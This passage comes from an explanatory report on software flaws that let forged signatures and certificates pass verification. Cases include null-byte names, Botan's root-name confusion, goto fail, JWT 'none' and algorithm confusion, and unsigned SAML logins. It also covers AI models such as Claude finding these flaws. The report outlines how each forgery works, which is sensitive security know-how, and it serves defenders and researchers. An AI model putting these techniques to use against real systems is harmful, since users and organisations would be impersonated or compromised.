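6. Revocation. The issuer may have withdrawn a certificate before its expiry date.

A forged chain can pass five of these checks. Several checks depend on the signature check, because anyone can write any name, date or permission into a certificate. The verifier can rely on those fields only after confirming that a trusted issuer signed them.

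### Website owners who could act as CAs

In August 2002 Mike Benham, later better known as Moxie Marlinspike, disclosed that Internet Explorer did not check whether a certificate's owner had the right to issue other certificates. Anyone who had bought an ordinary certificate for their own website could use its private key to sign a certificate for a bank. Their server would then send the forged bank certificate, their own genuine one and the CA's. Every signature in this chain was correct, the dates were valid and the names matched. The only fault was that the middle certificate belonged to someone who was not a CA.

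The mistake was in the Windows certificate library, so it affected other programs too. Microsoft patched it that September. The Konqueror browser's developers had made the same mistake independently, and Apple had to fix it in the iPhone's software as late as July 2011.

OpenSSL did check the right to issue, but a change in June 2015 could make the check stop one certificate too early. The change affected chains with more than one possible route to a root. For example, Root YR is itself a root, but older devices don't have it, so Let's Encrypt also signed it with ISRG Root X1. This is called *cross-signing*. A verifier that follows one route without reaching a root it trusts may need to go back and try another. OpenSSL's programmers added this second attempt to stop the library from rejecting genuine chains.

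The library kept a count of the certificates that came from the sender, because those were the ones it had to test. Certificates from its own trusted store were not in the count. OpenSSL's test case for the flaw, CVE-2015-1793, shows how the count went wrong:

1. The sender supplies a forged certificate, the ordinary website certificate whose key signed it, and a genuine intermediate. The count is 3.
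2. The library finds the intermediate's issuer in its own store and adds it to the chain. It can't find a root above that, so the attempt fails.
3. It removes the last two certificates. It then finds a trusted root in the store with the same name and key as the intermediate, which completes the chain.
4. It subtracts 2 from the count for the two certificates it removed, which leaves 1. But one of the two came from the store and was never in the count. The correct number is 2.

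OpenSSL checked the forged certificate, which did not claim to be a CA, but did not check the website certificate that had acted as one. Google researchers reported the flaw on 24 June, and OpenSSL released a fix on 9 July. The flaw affected only versions released that June, so it was in public releases for about four weeks before the fix.

### One name, two readings

Before a CA issues a certificate for a website, it checks that the applicant controls the website's name. This protects users only if the CA and the browser read the same name. In the summer of 2009, Marlinspike and Dan Kaminsky independently showed that they often read different names.

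The certificate format stores a name's length in front of it, so the name can contain any byte, including the null character (a byte with value zero). Programs written in C usually treat a null as the end of the text and ignore whatever follows. The owner of example.org could therefore request a certificate for a name made up of "court.gov", a null and ".example.org". The CA's software processed the whole name, which ended in example.org, so the CA sought approval from the owner of that domain. The resulting certificate and every link above it were genuine, but a browser stopped at the null and read the name as "court.gov".

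In Firefox's library, a certificate name with an asterisk before the null character matched every website. In October 2009, before Microsoft had patched Windows, someone published a certificate for PayPal and its private key, using a null character in the name.

Rejecting null characters did not fully solve the problem. In *PKI Layer Cake*, Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson (2009) described other ways to make a CA and a browser read a name differently, and warned that these would be harder to deal with than earlier attacks on certificates. An applicant's request to the CA can contain several name fields, and programs disagreed about which ones counted.

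An applicant could also hide a name in a field that the CA did not recognise. Each type of field has a numeric code, and the code for the website's name (the "common name") is 2.5.4.3. Suppose the applicant replaces the final 3 with 2⁶⁴ + 3. Software that handles large numbers correctly treats this as an unknown field, and a careless CA might copy it into the certificate without checking the contents. But a browser that keeps only the last 64 bits of the number is left with 3, so it reads the field as the website's name. The BERserk flaw in Mozilla's library relied on the same kind of overflow, but in lengths. The Frankencerts study of 2014 used such disagreements between verifiers to find their bugs.

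One verifier can also reject a genuine chain that another accepts. A 2026 demonstration used two root certificates with the same name, "Root CA", and the same public key. A standard tool printed identical descriptions of them, but they differed in two bytes that specified the name's text type. The type was PrintableString in one root and UTF8String in the other.

The website-level certificate below the two roots encoded its issuer's name as a UTF8String. OpenSSL accepted the certificate with either root. The verifier built into the Go programming language accepted it only with the root whose name used the same type, and otherwise reported that an unknown authority had signed it. Go searches for an issuer by the exact bytes of its name, so when the type differed, it found no candidate and checked no signature.

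So the demonstration shows a false rejection, which doesn't help a forger but can stop a working system. The user sneis (2019) had reported the same error to the Go project seven years earlier, in *crypto/x509*, after a CA renewed its certificate and the text type changed. The project labelled the report "Unfortunate", and its programmers have argued since about whether the behaviour is correct. If an AI checked court orders with Go, it might start refusing genuine ones after such a renewal. That is safer than obeying a forgery, and a court would soon notice, but whoever has to get the system running again may be tempted to loosen the check.

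### A stranger with the root's name

A chain ends when the verifier reaches a root, a certificate it already trusts, so it must be able to recognise one. In CurveBall, Windows recognised a root by its public key and ignored the generator. Version 3.11.0 of Botan, a cryptographic library for C++ programs, recognised a root by its name and its key identifier, a short label for the public key, without comparing the key itself.

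An attacker can copy both the name and the key identifier from a root certificate. Root certificates are public, since every browser and operating system contains a set of them, and whoever creates a certificate chooses what goes in each field. The key identifier is meant to help a verifier find the right issuer among several candidates, though it can look like better evidence than the name because CAs usually calculate it from the public key. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan*, RFC 5280 does not require programs to check that key identifiers match. If an attacker left the identifier out, Botan compared only the name.

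Copying a root's fields is normally harmless because the forger still doesn't have the root's private key, so the signature check fails. Botan lost that protection because it also applied the comparison to the first certificate in the chain, which belongs to the website. If this certificate had a root's name and identifier, Botan treated it as the root and ended the chain there.

The remaining checks then ran on a chain of one certificate, which the attacker had written. Botan checked the certificate's signature with the public key inside it, and the signature was correct because the attacker had signed with the matching private key. Botan didn't check for the right to issue certificates, since a lone trust anchor has issued none. The website's address matched because the attacker had put it in the certificate. Botan looked for revocation only below the trust anchor, where there were no certificates.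 It never loaded the real root's public key or any limits on the names that the root could certify. OpenSSL rejected the same forged certificate.

The flaw came from a wrong assumption about what one of the library's functions checked. NVD's *CVE-2026-34580 Detail* explains that the function, "certificate_known", returned "true" if the trusted store held any certificate with a matching name and identifier. When Botan's programmers extended the code that builds chains in version 3.11.0, they assumed that "true" meant the two certificates were identical, as the function's name suggested.

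Anthropic's Claude model found the flaw, and a researcher at the company confirmed it and reported it on 27 March 2026. Botan fixed it in version 3.11.1, released on 6 April. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, but it probably reached fewer machines than that score suggests, because only version 3.11.0 had it. Debian's *CVE-2026-34580* notes that Debian, a widely used version of Linux, never released 3.11.0.

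An attacker could have used the flaw to impersonate any website to a program that relied on Botan, including a ministry's site from which an AI fetches its orders. The flaw was less useful for forging a signed document. The forger had to put the root's name in the certificate's field for the holder's name, which is usually where a document's signer is identified. A website's address goes in a separate field, which the forger could fill in freely.

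Anthropic suggested comparing the complete certificates, or putting the trusted store's own copy into the chain. Either change would have stopped this attack, and the equivalent change would have prevented both Windows flaws.

### Revoked certificates that still work

If a thief copies a court's private key, the court can ask its CA to revoke the certificate. The CA then adds the certificate's serial number to a signed *revocation list*, or returns "revoked" to programs that check the certificate's status online. The certificate itself doesn't change, so a program that doesn't check for revocation will keep accepting it.

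GoAhead is a small web server that manufacturers build into routers, printers and industrial controllers. Its developer, EmbedThis, says it runs on hundreds of millions of devices. Some of these devices use certificates to decide who may connect, and manufacturers can supply a revocation list to block stolen or retired machines. Féry (2026), in *Choose Your Backend*, found that the server loaded this list but never used it.

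GoAhead passes the list of revoked certificates to OpenSSL, its default library for secure connections. OpenSSL checks the list only if the program also turns on a separate option, which GoAhead's programmers had not done. The server started without a warning because the list had loaded correctly. GoAhead had code to refuse a connection if OpenSSL reported a revoked certificate, but OpenSSL never checked the list and so never reported one. When Féry tried to connect to GoAhead 6.1.0 with a revoked certificate, the server accepted the connection.

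The flaw affected versions 3.4.5 to 6.1.0, and the fix was a single line that switches the option on. The Hacker News' *GoAhead TLS Flaws Allow Revoked Client Certificates and Enable Session Decryption* (2026) reports that manufacturers received the corrected version on 2 August and that it became public on 12 October. Each manufacturer still has to pass the fix on to its devices.

EmbedThis rated the flaw in its own software 9.1 out of 10 for severity. That is high for an attack that works only on devices with a revocation list, and only for someone who holds a genuine certificate that a CA has revoked. But the flaw affected the customers who had set up revocation and had reason to believe it was working.

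Software that checks revocation lists can still accept a revoked certificate. Some CAs split a long list into parts. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4428* describes how a logic error made AWS-LC, Amazon's cryptographic library, reject some legitimate parts, so a revoked certificate could pass. Session resumption, which saves work by letting a returning visitor continue an earlier secure session, caused a different problem at Cloudflare in 2022. Mehra's *mTLS client certificate revocation vulnerability with TLS Session Resumption* reports that some visitors could resume old sessions after their certificates had been revoked, even if a customer had set its firewall to block them. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had exploited this.

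Many programs don't check whether certificates have been revoked, so eMudhra's weak keys required many separate fixes. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (Jackson, 2026) lists the fixes for Python's and Rust's certificate packages as ready and the one for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, as pending.

Another CA, Sectigo, had cross-signed the eMudhra intermediates, so the same weak key could appear in more than one certificate. A program that blocked only one of those certificates might have accepted another. Cisco Talos explains that the update to Go avoided this by rejecting any chain that contains one of the eight public keys, whichever certificate contains the key.

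### Goethe logs in

In 2019, government software called eIDAS-Node failed to check a signature. The European Commission developed the program, which EU member states can use to connect their national electronic identity systems. Under an EU regulation called eIDAS, citizens of one member state can use their national electronic identity to log in to services in another, for example to file taxes or open a bank account.

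If an Italian wants to use a German service, the German node sends a request to the Italian one. The Italian system checks the person's identity, and the Italian node replies with a signed SAML statement. The German node must then check whether the certificate behind that signature belongs to a genuine node.

The security company SEC Consult examined the program in June 2019. SEC Consult's *My Name Is Johann Wolfgang Von Goethe* recounts that its researchers were able to log in as the poet, who died in 1832, and could have done the same as any living citizen. Ettlinger, in *Authentication Bypass In eIDAS-Node*, sets out how the program decided whether to trust a certificate:

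1. If the certificate was in the node's trusted store, the program accepted it.
2. Otherwise, the program read the issuer's name in the certificate and looked for another certificate with that name, either in the store or in the message itself.
3. If that issuer's certificate led to a trusted one, the program accepted the sender's certificate.

The program never checked whether the issuer had signed the sender's certificate. It also didn't check whether the issuer had the right to issue certificates, which Internet Explorer had failed to check in 2002. A forger could make a certificate, name a trusted issuer in it, and use it to sign a statement about anyone. The program would look up the real issuer, find that it was trusted, and so accept the forgery.

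Botan likewise accepted a copied name in place of a signature, but there the forger claimed to be the root, while in eIDAS-Node the forger claimed only that a trusted issuer had approved them. According to Anthropic's list of disclosures (2026), CVE-2026-5501, a flaw that Claude found in wolfSSL in 2026, also let a certificate at the bottom of a chain get past the signature check.

Sophos pointed out that an attacker would have had to control or impersonate an eIDAS node. Impersonating one was probably easier than it sounds, since nodes identify themselves with the certificates that the program failed to check.

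SEC Consult confirmed the flaw in version 2.3, the newest at the time, and INCIBE's *CVE-2019-18632* (2019) lists every version before 2.3.1 as affected, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. SEC Consult contacted the Commission's support team on 4 July. The Commission confirmed the flaw on 25 July and had privately sent the corrected version, 2.3.1, to member states by 8 August. It then asked SEC Consult to delay publication because some affected parties needed more time to install the update. They had first discussed publishing in late September, but the advisory did not appear until 29 October. SEC Consult advised everyone running the software to check whether anyone had already exploited the flaw.

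Version 2.1 had a different fault. It called a library function that returned "true" or "false" depending on whether the certificate was trusted, but the program ignored the result, so a forger didn't even need to copy an issuer's name. The Commission had already fixed this fault in version 2.2.

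## How do programs turn a failed or missing check into acceptance?

In eIDAS-Node 2.1, the library returned the correct result, but the program that called it ignored that result. Programs have also misread the library's result, skipped the check, treated the signature as optional or let the sender choose how to check it. A forger can usually exploit one of these mistakes with very little mathematics, and sometimes without a signature.

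### Errors that count as "yes"

OpenSSL's function for verifying signatures has three possible results. It returns 1 if the signature is valid, 0 if it is invalid and −1 if an error occurs, for example because the signature is too garbled to read. Suppose the AI that manages a company's accounts checks court orders like this:

```
result = verify(order, signature, court_key)
if result:
    freeze_account(order)
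```

In C, PHP, Python and many other languages, "if" treats 0 as false and every other number as true, including −1.

| Result | Meaning | "if result" | "if result equals 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | valid | accept | accept |
| 0 | invalid | reject | reject |
| −1 | error | accept | reject |

A forger whose signature is well formed but wrong gets a 0 and fails. One who attaches garbage may get a −1 and succeed.

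OpenSSL (2009) disclosed that several functions in its own library made this mistake, treating an error from the verification function as a valid signature (CVE-2008-5077). Programs that used OpenSSL to connect to a server could accept a malformed signature if the server's certificate had a DSA or elliptic-curve key. The patch corrected the tests in ten source files, mostly by making them reject negative results, which signal errors, as well as zero.

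oCERT, a group that coordinated security repairs for open-source software, found similar mistakes in nine other packages. They included NTP, which sets computers' clocks, BIND, which looks up internet addresses, and older software for Belgium's electronic identity cards.

In July 2026, more than 17 years later, the same mistake came to light in a miniOrange plugin that lets people log in to WordPress sites through SAML. PHP's version of the OpenSSL function returns the same three numbers, and the plugin treated the result as true or false. Intruder's *CVE-2026-15981* (2026) explains that an attacker could send a login statement naming any existing user, including an administrator, with a signature malformed enough to cause an error. The free edition alone had about 10,000 active installations, according to the WordPress security company Wordfence. *One slug, seven editions* (Jong, 2026) gives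 a one-line fix that accepts the signature only if the result is exactly 1.

*The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues, 2012) describes a mistake in Lynx, a text-only web browser that used the GnuTLS library. GnuTLS returned a negative number for some failures, but for others, including a certificate from an untrusted authority, it returned 0 and recorded the problem in a separate variable. Lynx checked that variable only when the result was negative, so it accepted certificates from untrusted authorities.

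### Checks that never run

In February 2014 Apple fixed a function that performed several steps in order and jumped to the end if one of them failed. Simplified, the code looked like this:

```
err = add_to_hash(random_numbers);  if (err != 0) goto fail;
err = add_to_hash(temporary_key);   if (err != 0) goto fail;
                                    goto fail;
err = check_signature(signature);   if (err != 0) goto fail;
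fail:
return err;
```

The third "goto fail" is a stray duplicate with no condition attached, so the program always jumps to the end at that point and never checks the signature. Because the previous step succeeded, "err" is still 0, and the function returns 0, which means success.

The missing check would have tied a secure connection to the website's certificate. A server sends a temporary key for the connection and signs it with the private key that matches its certificate. Without the check, an attacker could send a bank's genuine certificate, which is public, and sign the temporary key with some other key or not at all. ImperialViolet's *Apple's SSL/TLS bug* (2014) points out that even a program that accepted only that certificate for the bank would probably have been fooled, because the attacker would be sending the genuine one.

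The flaw affected most software that made secure connections on iPhones and Macs, though not Chrome or Firefox. Two popular compilers gave no warning about the unreachable lines, even with the setting that supposedly turns on all warnings. Testing for the flaw was difficult because it required a server that deliberately signed with the wrong key. ImperialViolet's test page used such a server, and any device that could load the page had the flaw.

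A program can also skip a check when messages arrive in an order its programmers did not expect. Some servers require a certificate from each client. Such a server should process data only after the client has sent its certificate, a signature proving that it holds the matching private key, and a "Finished" message, in that order. Botan, the C++ library that also mistook copied names for trusted roots, processed data that arrived before "Finished". A client could therefore skip all three messages and still have its data processed, according to the NVD entry for the flaw, CVE-2026-34582. If an AI took orders over such a connection, a stranger could have sent it orders without a certificate.

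### Signatures as an optional extra

Companies use SolarWinds Web Help Desk to manage requests for technical support. Kervella (2026), in *Signature Optional*, took the program apart and found two mistakes in how it handled SAML logins, together listed as CVE-2026-28323. In outline, it did this:

```
if certificate_installed:
    check_signature(statement)
log_in(statement.username)

check_signature(statement):
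    if statement has no signature:
        write a warning to the log
        return true
    if the signature is invalid:
        raise an error
    return true
```

The table shows the outcome in each case.

| Login statement | No certificate installed | Certificate installed |
|---|---|---|
| No signature | accept | accept |
| Invalid signature | accept | reject |
| Valid signature | accept | accept |

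An attacker who knew a username could log in by leaving out the signature. The code that called the signature check ignored its result, so only an error, not a result of "false", could stop the login. The program also didn't check the statement's date, its issuer or the system it was meant for, so an old statement written for another company's software would have worked too.

*Zero-Click, No Signature Required* (Zaltsman, 2026) describes a similar flaw in a service that railway companies use to track their locomotives. The service's SAML library verified a statement's signature only if the statement had one. Ultra Red, the security company Zaltsman works for, wrote an unsigned statement naming a real employee, whose email address was public, and the service accepted it and let the company in. More than 25 customer portals had the same flaw. An intruder could have watched live video from locomotives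 and tracked their positions.

Zaltsman calls "verify signatures when present" a default that looks reasonable. It looks reasonable partly because a SAML login server can sign the statement, the message around it or both, so a library has to tolerate a missing signature in one of those places. But the library must reject a message when both signatures are missing. If it doesn't, an attacker needs nothing from the login server, whereas signature wrapping requires something the server has signed.

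### Letting the sender choose the check

A JSON Web Token, or JWT, is a short signed statement, often about who a user is. OpenID Connect, the login standard that WorkOS suggests as a replacement for SAML, uses these tokens. Each has a header that names the algorithm, followed by the content and the signature.

McLean (2015), in *Critical vulnerabilities in JSON Web Token libraries*, reported two flaws that many JWT libraries shared. Both came from functions that worked roughly like this:

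```
verify(token, key):
    if token.algorithm == "none":
        return true
    if token.algorithm == "HMAC":
        return keyed_hash(key, token.text) == token.signature
    if token.algorithm == "RSA":
        return rsa_check(key, token.text, token.signature)
```

The JWT standard includes the algorithm "none" for tokens that some other mechanism already protects. A forger could write "none" in the header and leave out the signature. Spilman (2015), in *Signature Bypass in several JSON Web Token Libraries (CVEs Needed?)*, notes that this worked even when the program had supplied a key, which a program does only when it expects a signature. Blocking the word "none" was not always enough. Tervoort (2023), in *Three New Attacks Against JSON Web Tokens*, lists the spelling "nOne" as a way past such filters.

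The second flaw, *algorithm confusion*, depends on the difference between RSA and HMAC. With HMAC, the sender and receiver each use the same secret key to compute a hash of the message, and there is no public key. Anyone who can check an HMAC can also create one, so the key has to stay secret.

Suppose a court signs its orders with RSA, and the AI checks them by calling verify(token, court_public_key). A forger writes an order, puts "HMAC" in the header and computes the keyed hash with the court's public key as the secret. The function reads "HMAC", computes the same hash with the same key and accepts the order because the two hashes match. That check would be correct for a token that really used HMAC, but here the forger chose the algorithm and everyone knows the key. wolfSSL let a certificate cause a similar mismatch when it skipped a hash.

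The miniOrange plugin also had this flaw. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-15013 Detail*, the plugin read the algorithm from the login statement instead of enforcing the one in its own settings, then converted the login server's RSA public key into an HMAC secret. Login servers publish that key, so an attacker could download it.

Wordfence dates this flaw to 15 July 2026, eight days before the misread error code. Version 5.4.4 of the free edition fixed the algorithm confusion but still accepted errors as valid signatures, so website owners who installed it promptly soon had to update again. By August attackers were trying to break into sites that used the plugin.

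A program can prevent algorithm confusion by specifying one algorithm and rejecting all others. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* compares code written by AI models with answers on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another.

 In that 2026 comparison, the human answers often omitted this step, while the AI models included it by default.

### What the studies count

Most studies of such mistakes cover certificate checks and encryption, not signed documents. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, a 2026 paper, summarises two earlier studies. Lazar and colleagues examined published vulnerabilities and found that their main source was applications misusing cryptography. Egele and colleagues found at least one such misuse in 10,327 of 11,748 Android apps (88%).

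Georgiev and colleagues tested programs other than browsers by redirecting their connections to an attack server. The server presented certificates that the programs should have rejected, including a genuine one issued to a different website. Payment software from Amazon and PayPal accepted a bad certificate, as did the Android app of Chase, a large US bank. The programs were not a random sample, so the results don't give a failure rate, but they show that the mistakes reached software that handled money.

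An Android app can replace the system's standard certificate check with its own. *From base cases to backdoors* (Olaiya and Nadkarni, 2025) reports 21,682 pieces of code that did so in a set of 20,508 apps, most of which control smart devices. Of these replacements, 7,417 (34.2%) were empty, so they accepted every certificate. Another 1,632 checked whether the certificate had expired, but 62.5% of those checked nothing else. Some replacements only wrote the certificate to a log.

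These percentages describe only replacement checks, not apps in general. The researchers did not test whether attackers could exploit the flaws, and some of the code may never run. But automated tools would miss many of the mistakes. Olaiya and Nadkarni gave six popular tools 23 basic examples of misuse, covering both encryption and certificate checks, and there were 12 that none of the tools could handle.

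AI models now write much of this kind of code. *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (Lu, Spero and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on writing short Java programs that used security functions. Of the usable programs from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 36.6% contained a known mistake. When the researchers included descriptions of known mistakes in the request, they found none in 1,016 usable programs. The model had one attempt at each program, with reasoning turned off, so a coding agent that tests its own work might do better.

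Neither model made a detectable mistake in the digital-signature tasks, but the researchers looked for 13 types of mistake, and misreading a verification result was not one of them. That mistake is also harder to make in Java, because its standard verification function returns only true or false and reports errors separately.

### How much is the programmer's fault?

Georgiev and colleagues mainly blame library designers. They found that the libraries were mostly correct, but that programmers misunderstood their options and results. For example, in cURL, a popular tool for fetching data from servers, the option for checking the name in a certificate accepted three values: 0 for no check, 1 to check that the certificate contained some name, and 2 to check that it was the right one. Programmers at Amazon and PayPal tried to turn the check on by setting the option to "true", which the software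 converted to 1. Leaving it at the default value, 2, would have been safer.

*The Most Dangerous Code in the World* called this interface "almost perversely bad". Stenberg (2012), in a message with the same title to cURL's mailing list, took the remark to be about that single option. cURL's developers then changed the option. According to curl, later versions first refused the value 1 and kept the existing setting. Since version 7.66.0 they have treated 1 and 2 the same, so the line that made PayPal's software unsafe in 2012 would now do what its programmer intended.

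The people who maintained OpenSSL also misread its three results, so the mistake is hard to blame on careless outsiders. The documentation was correct, but evidently that wasn't enough to prevent the mistake.

Someone had to write code to replace Android's working standard certificate check with an empty one, so confusing design doesn't explain that flaw. Georgiev and colleagues quote programmers on internet forums asking how to turn checks off and thanking those who explained it. They suspect that the code in Chase's app was a temporary measure that someone forgot to remove. At SolarWinds, the log warning shows that a programmer had thought about missing signatures and decided to accept them.

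Olaiya and Nadkarni found signs of deliberate concealment in encryption code. Some apps named a secure encryption mode in their source code, then changed letters in that name while running to select a weaker mode. The researchers suggest that developers may do this because of tight deadlines, or that contractors with no stake in the product may want to get past a company's quality checks. Better documentation would not stop someone who is deliberately hiding a weak choice.

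Apple's extra line fits neither explanation. ImperialViolet describes it as a simple mistake and argues that having a colleague review each change can catch such errors.

Changing a library can protect every program that installs the new version, so it does more good than blaming programmers, though they deserve some of the blame. cURL's change protected programs whose programmers had never heard of the problem. SolarWinds replaced its own SAML code with a widely used library, Spring Security, which rejects unsigned statements by default. When Kervella tried the forged login again, it failed at the first check.

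## Who finds these flaws first, and have attackers used them?

A verifier that accepts forgeries seems to work until someone tries one, because genuine signatures still pass and nothing crashes. Users have nothing to complain about, as they soon would if it rejected genuine signatures and they couldn't log in or install updates. Java accepted two zeros as a signature for more than a year before Madden reported it.

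Programmers' own tests often had the same gap. *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations* (Brubaker, Jana and colleagues, 2014) introduced the first method for testing certificate checks on a large scale. According to the paper's slides, OpenSSL came with 44 test certificates at the time, and CyaSSL, since renamed wolfSSL, came with nine. Most were well-formed, so a function that always returned "valid" would probably have passed most of the tests.

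Plain fuzzing doesn't fill this gap. Random bytes almost never form a certificate that a program can read. Fuzzers also usually look for crashes, and a program doesn't crash when it accepts a certificate it should reject.

### Certificates made from spare parts

Brubaker and colleagues collected 243,246 real certificates from the internet and recombined their parts into "frankencerts". Each had a new key and up to ten optional fields, such as permitted uses, with most values copied from randomly chosen real certificates. The researchers signed the frankencerts with a test certificate authority that they had configured every library to trust. The signatures were therefore correct, but the contents could be absurd, such as a chain that included an issuer with no right to issue certificates.

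The researchers also had to know which of these certificates a library should reject. They gave each certificate to several libraries and looked for disagreements, a method called *differential testing*, because writing a perfect verifier would have been as hard as the task they were testing. If OpenSSL accepts a certificate and Mozilla's NSS rejects it, one of them is probably wrong. The researchers tested 8,127,600 frankencerts and found 208 distinct patterns of disagreement, which they traced to 15 causes.

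One cause was in the GnuTLS library. The oldest type of certificate, version 1, has no field showing whether its holder is a CA. GnuTLS's programmers meant to accept such certificates only as roots the user had chosen to trust, but the code changed one setting while the function that decided whether to accept a certificate read another. If a program trusted a version 1 root, anyone with an ordinary certificate from that root could issue certificates for any website. None of the real chains the researchers had collected contained a version 1 intermediate, so normal use would not have revealed the mistake.

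Differential testing can't find a mistake that every library shares. The frankencerts all followed the certificate format's grammar, so they also missed another GnuTLS flaw, in which the library treated some errors in malformed certificates as success. They would probably have missed CurveBall too, because each frankencert had a fresh random key and that attack needed a trusted root's key with a different generator.

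### Tests with known answers

Project Wycheproof, the test collection that exposed Java's two-zeros flaw, is simpler. Each test comes with the correct answer, so a programmer needs only one library to run it. But someone has to think of a mistake before they can write a test for it.

*Symbolic execution* is a way to look for mistakes that nobody has thought of. The tool runs a program with unknowns instead of actual values and records the conditions that lead to each result. If the conditions for accepting a certificate don't include its start date, the library isn't checking that date. PolarSSL, one of the libraries in the 2014 study, had this fault. The method is hard to scale because the tool has to keep track of the conditions throughout the run. Brubaker and colleagues measured almost 28 million instructions when OpenSSL checked a chain of just one certificate with no optional fields.

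Some researchers have therefore concentrated on smaller tasks. The tool Morpheus tests how libraries check the padding, label and hash in an RSA signature, the layout that Bleichenbacher's 2006 forgery exploited. It compares each library with a reference verifier that its developers mathematically proved correct, so it can find mistakes that all the libraries share. Morpheus tested 45 libraries and programs and found 13 significant kinds of deviation from the standard, five of which could allow forgery. But building it took a lot of expert work, and the reference verifier covers only this format.

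In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Aiding Compliance Testing of PKCS#1-v1.5*, Kozyreva and Hoque (2026) examined whether a language model could do some of that work. They wrote a formal description of the RSA layout, and a program altered it at random, for example by deleting a field or adding a byte at the end. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, a small model, then wrote a script to generate test inputs that fitted each altered description. The researchers ran 30,000 of these inputs on 48 libraries and programs and used Morpheus's reference verifier to determine the correct answers.

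The tests reproduced ten of the 13 known kinds of deviation, including all five that could allow forgery. They also found a new one in a library called LibTomCrypt, which accepted a layout without its first byte. All but three of the 1,500 scripts ran, but only 262 (17.5%) followed the altered description faithfully. In 17 cases the model produced a standard layout instead of the altered one, so the script didn't test the alteration.

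The method could tolerate so many errors because a faulty test is still an unusual input, and the reference verifier still gives the right answer for it. But counting the scripts that ran would greatly overestimate how much was tested. Kozyreva and Hoque blame the model's errors for all three deviations they missed. They tried only one small model, so the results are a poor guide to what the strongest models can do.

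Neither Morpheus nor the new tests found a forgery that recent versions of OpenSSL, Mbed TLS or wolfSSL would accept. They found only genuine layouts that these versions wrongly rejected. The wolfSSL version was 5.9.1, released in April after an AI model found flaws in other parts of the library.

### Flaws that AI models found in 2026

Before Claude Mythos Preview examined the wolfSSL library, the company behind it was already using fuzzers, outside audits and two AI tools of its own, and spending thousands of dollars a month on other models. The company reports that Mythos Preview's findings led to eight CVEs for flaws the other methods had missed, and it has little reason to exaggerate the failures of its own testing.

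Anthropic's public list now contains 13 CVEs for wolfSSL. Three of these flaws, including the missing hash and the two zeros, make the software accept invalid signatures or certificates. Another three let altered messages pass other kinds of authenticity check, and most of the rest are memory errors. A model that reads code can detect that two functions make different assumptions without first finding an input that exposes the problem. Chainguard's AI-driven scanner found the Sigstore flaw, in which one signature could be accepted for any program.

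AI has also helped find SAML flaws. Cyber Security News' *Claude AI Finds SAML Security Flaws* describes how a researcher at Oblique Security built a testing system around Claude Opus. The researcher told the model what an attacker could do, without asking it to look for particular known bugs. Claude first searched for odd behaviour in how each program read XML, then tried to turn that behaviour into a working attack. It could completely bypass the login check in four projects: authentik, OneUptime, the PHP library LightSAML and a Java library called saml-client. Three of the bypasses used signature wrapping.

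The authentik flaw involved comments, which are notes in an XML file that programs are supposed to ignore. Canonicalization typically removes them before hashing, so adding one doesn't invalidate a signature. Suppose the login server signs a statement for a user named "admin2". If an attacker inserts a comment before the "2", authentik reads only the text before it, "admin". According to authentik's *CVE-2026-57580 / GHSA-35v6-hv2g-6992*, the attack worked only if an administrator had chosen to match users by name or email address, which is not the default.

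authentik credits four reporters with that flaw. authentik's *GHSA-cqj8-fxxf-9pg7* credits ten with another, in which the software accepted login statements meant for other services and accepted the same statement more than once. Some of them may have worked together, but several people probably found each flaw independently. An attacker could have done the same.

### More reports than patches

Anthropic publishes figures for all the vulnerabilities its models find in open-source software, most of which have nothing to do with signatures.

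| Stage | Number at 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without outside review, so some may be false alarms. It says many confirmed flaws remain unreported because people can't process them fast enough. Only eight of the roughly 95 CVEs on its public list are flaws that let a certificate, signature or similar authenticity check accept something it should reject.

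About 12% of the reported flaws have a known patch. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) had criticised the low number of fixes about two months earlier, when there were 421. By November, there were almost 12,000 more possible flaws and 208 more patches.

Garrity, who works for the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while its detailed ledger showed 202. Anthropic had updated the ledger in bulk only twice, which may explain part of the gap. In 18 cases, the maintainers had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, but the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

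Anthropic's 94% confirmation rate also calls for caution, because it includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Garrity cites the experience of Daniel Stenberg, cURL's lead developer, with five findings from Mythos. One was a real vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. These criticisms make the totals less impressive, but they don't cast doubt on the signature flaws in wolfSSL, Botan and Mastodon, which the developers confirmed and fixed.

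Fast discovery helps defenders if users install the fix before attackers learn about the flaw. This is most likely with well-maintained software. wolfSSL says it fixes reported flaws in 36 hours on average, and Sigstore's maintainers released their fixes on the day they received the report.

An attacker can find a flaw by comparing a program before and after it is patched. Researchers reproduced CurveBall within two days of Microsoft's update. GoAhead's fix reaches a router or printer only after the manufacturer passes it on. Waiting to publish a fix is also risky, because someone else may find the same flaw in the meantime, and better AI models make that more likely.

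In the short run, faster discovery probably helps people defending software that updates itself and people attacking devices that are rarely updated. Over several years, it could leave fewer old mistakes for attackers to find, but only if maintainers can work through the reports.

### What attackers are known to have done

Researchers have demonstrated far more of these attacks than criminals have been caught using. The table sorts the main cases by the strongest public evidence for each.

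| Evidence | Cases |
|---|---|
| Theft or intrusion | Wormhole in 2022, Fortinet in 2025, a site using miniOrange's plugin in 2026 |
| Scanning or attempted connections | Other sites using miniOrange's plugin, eMudhra's weak keys |
| Official reports of exploitation without details | CurveBall |
| Demonstrations by researchers | Java's two zeros, the wolfSSL and Botan certificate flaws, ruby-saml, altered PDFs and Office documents |

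The eMudhra case involved bad keys, but it belongs here because an attacker would have used them to get forgeries accepted.

### The Wormhole theft

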